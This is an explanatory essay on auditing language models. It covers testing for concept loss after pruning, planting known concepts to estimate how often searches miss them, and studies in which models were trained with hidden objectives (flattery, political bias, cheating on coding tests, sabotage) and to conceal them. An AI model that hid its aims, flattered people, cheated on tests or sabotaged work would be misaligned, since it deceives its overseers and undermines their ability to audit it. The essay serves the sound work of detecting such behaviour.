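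The auditor changes the model's activations and checks how its answers change. In an invented example, the original model flags 94% of storage hazards and a pruned copy flags 55%. The auditor finds the direction in the original's activations that separates hazardous from safe storage, then removes it. The original then flags only 21% of the hazards. Removing a random direction instead leaves the figure at 93%, so the original relies on the hazard direction in particular.

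Next, the auditor runs both models on the same reports and copies the original model's value along this direction into the pruned model, which is possible because pruning left the layer's dimensions in place. The pruned model now flags 88% of the hazards without flagging more safe reports than before. Its later layers can evidently still use the information, and the loss at or before this layer explains most of the drop in performance.

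A removal that changed nothing would have been harder to interpret, as in the bracket experiments described earlier. A large change can also be misleading if the removal damages the model in general, so the auditor should also test the model on unrelated tasks.

### Plant known concepts

So far the auditor has tested only known concepts, and does not know how many others the search would have missed. To estimate that number, the auditor plants new concepts by training the model on them at a known frequency, then counts how many survive and how many a colleague finds without being told what they are. SynthSAEBench applies a similar idea to artificial activations, but planting concepts in a real model also tests the model and the people who search it.

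In the invented example, the auditor makes up 20 pairs of fictional chemicals that are dangerous together. Each pair appears in one of every 10,000 reports used to train the original model further. Probes detect all 20 pairs in the original but only nine in a newly pruned copy. A colleague who has not seen the list searches a sparse autoencoder trained on the copy and finds two of the nine.

Pruning often removes concepts as rare as the storage hazard, so that case was not an unlucky exception. With only 20 pairs, the true survival rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The colleague's result also shows that failing to find a concept in this autoencoder is weak evidence that the copy lacks it.

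The auditor concludes that pruning caused a harmful loss of the storage hazard concept, but little or no loss of the gas leak and disabled alarm concepts. The alarm latent was missing because of a fault in the autoencoder. The company should screen for storage hazards with the original model, or train the pruned copy on more examples of them and repeat the tests. This verdict covers only the three listed concepts, in reports like those in the test set.

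### What planted aims have shown

Researchers have mostly used planted targets to test whether auditors can find hidden aims, which a model acts on, rather than faint traces of rare concepts. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues described earlier. They also trained the model to conceal its aim, so the four teams could not discover it just by asking the model.

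Auditing a single model gives little idea of how often audits fail. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half the versions on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

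An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding a tool that generated many varied texts for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%, the largest improvement. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

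Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the search never reports one that isn't there. If a search with a 58% success rate finds nothing, the probability falls to 30%. If the success rate is 22%, it falls only to 44%. How much a failed search should reassure the auditor therefore depends on how closely the planted behaviours resemble the real one.

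Individual results varied just as much. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. In one version of that model, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Another model cheated on coding tests. Its autoencoder had relevant latents, for the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to work out the cheating from them. The result of a planted test therefore depends on the person or agent using the tool as well as on the tool.

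The case closest to a rare trigger was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no tool that read or changed the model's activations helped. But when the agent had the model write many user messages, some were from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, an input the agent would not have thought to try. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

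In January 2026, Anthropic tested a lighter version of the audits it performs before releasing models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A human auditor working with an automated agent had two hours and identified all five correctly.

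The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and in its notes on individual transcripts it almost always recognised sabotage when it occurred. But the averages obscured this evidence because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. Averaging recall over common and rare concepts causes the same problem. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

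These exercises may exaggerate how well audits work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that develop in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also tests interpretability tools on planted behaviours, says it is unclear whether its results carry over to natural ones. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools, but probably overestimate how often audits would succeed on real models.

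### Concepts that nobody listed

The main objection to the procedure is that it detects the loss of a concept only if someone thought to list it. In the invented example, the pruned copy might also have lost the ability to recognise falsified inspection records. Nobody tested this, so the verdict would be the same either way. Planted concepts help estimate how often a search misses a concept, but they don't show which real concepts it missed.

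One partial test is to examine what a tool fails to reconstruct. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared dictionary on four language models and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. They then trained a second autoencoder on the reconstruction errors, which contain what the shared dictionary could not express. Common concepts no longer take up most of this autoencoder's dictionary, which leaves more room for unusual ones.

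Wu and Che planted three odd aims, including advertising a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. In every test, the latent that best distinguished prompts about the planted aim from ordinary prompts encoded that aim. For one of the models, they also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a dictionary shared by two models, where the highest-ranked relevant latents came 12th and 9th respectively. Suppressing the most relevant directions in the reconstruction errors eliminated the planted behaviour, though it could make the answers more generic.

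This is impressive, but Wu and Che ranked the latents using prompts that they knew would trigger each aim. An auditor looking for an unknown aim would not have such prompts. In another test, they planted nothing and compared political prompts with others. They found that one model, Qwen2.5, tended to frame social issues in terms of law and order, and that suppressing the relevant directions reduced this tendency. But they had still chosen politics as the subject.

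The method also treats something as normal if all the reference models share it. If all four have learned how to make a nerve agent, that knowledge may never appear in the fifth model's reconstruction errors.

An auditor can compare two versions of a model without first choosing a subject to test. The company could run the original and the pruned copy on a large collection of reports, sort the reports by how much the two models' answers or activations differ, and read those with the largest differences. If falsified inspection records kept appearing among them, the auditor would have found a concept to add to the list. Hooker and colleagues used a similar comparison to find the images that pruning affects. However, this method requires a version of the model from before the loss, and it cannot reveal a concept that the original never learned.

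A third approach is to search without labels for anything unexpected. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than detect known ones. Smith and colleagues had some success with this, as latents quickly led them to the formatting differences in their data. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour, but no longer expect the method to transform the field. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods revealed similar flaws in datasets, so the case for sparse autoencoders as the best tool for discovery is not yet strong.

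All three approaches need inputs that contain the unlisted concept. If it occurs once in 100 million tokens, an auditor must run 300 million tokens through the model for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and must then notice it among everything else that looks unusual. Tools that generate varied prompts may produce such inputs sooner, as they did with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The auditor can estimate how well any of these approaches works by planting concepts, keeping them off the list, and counting how many it detects.
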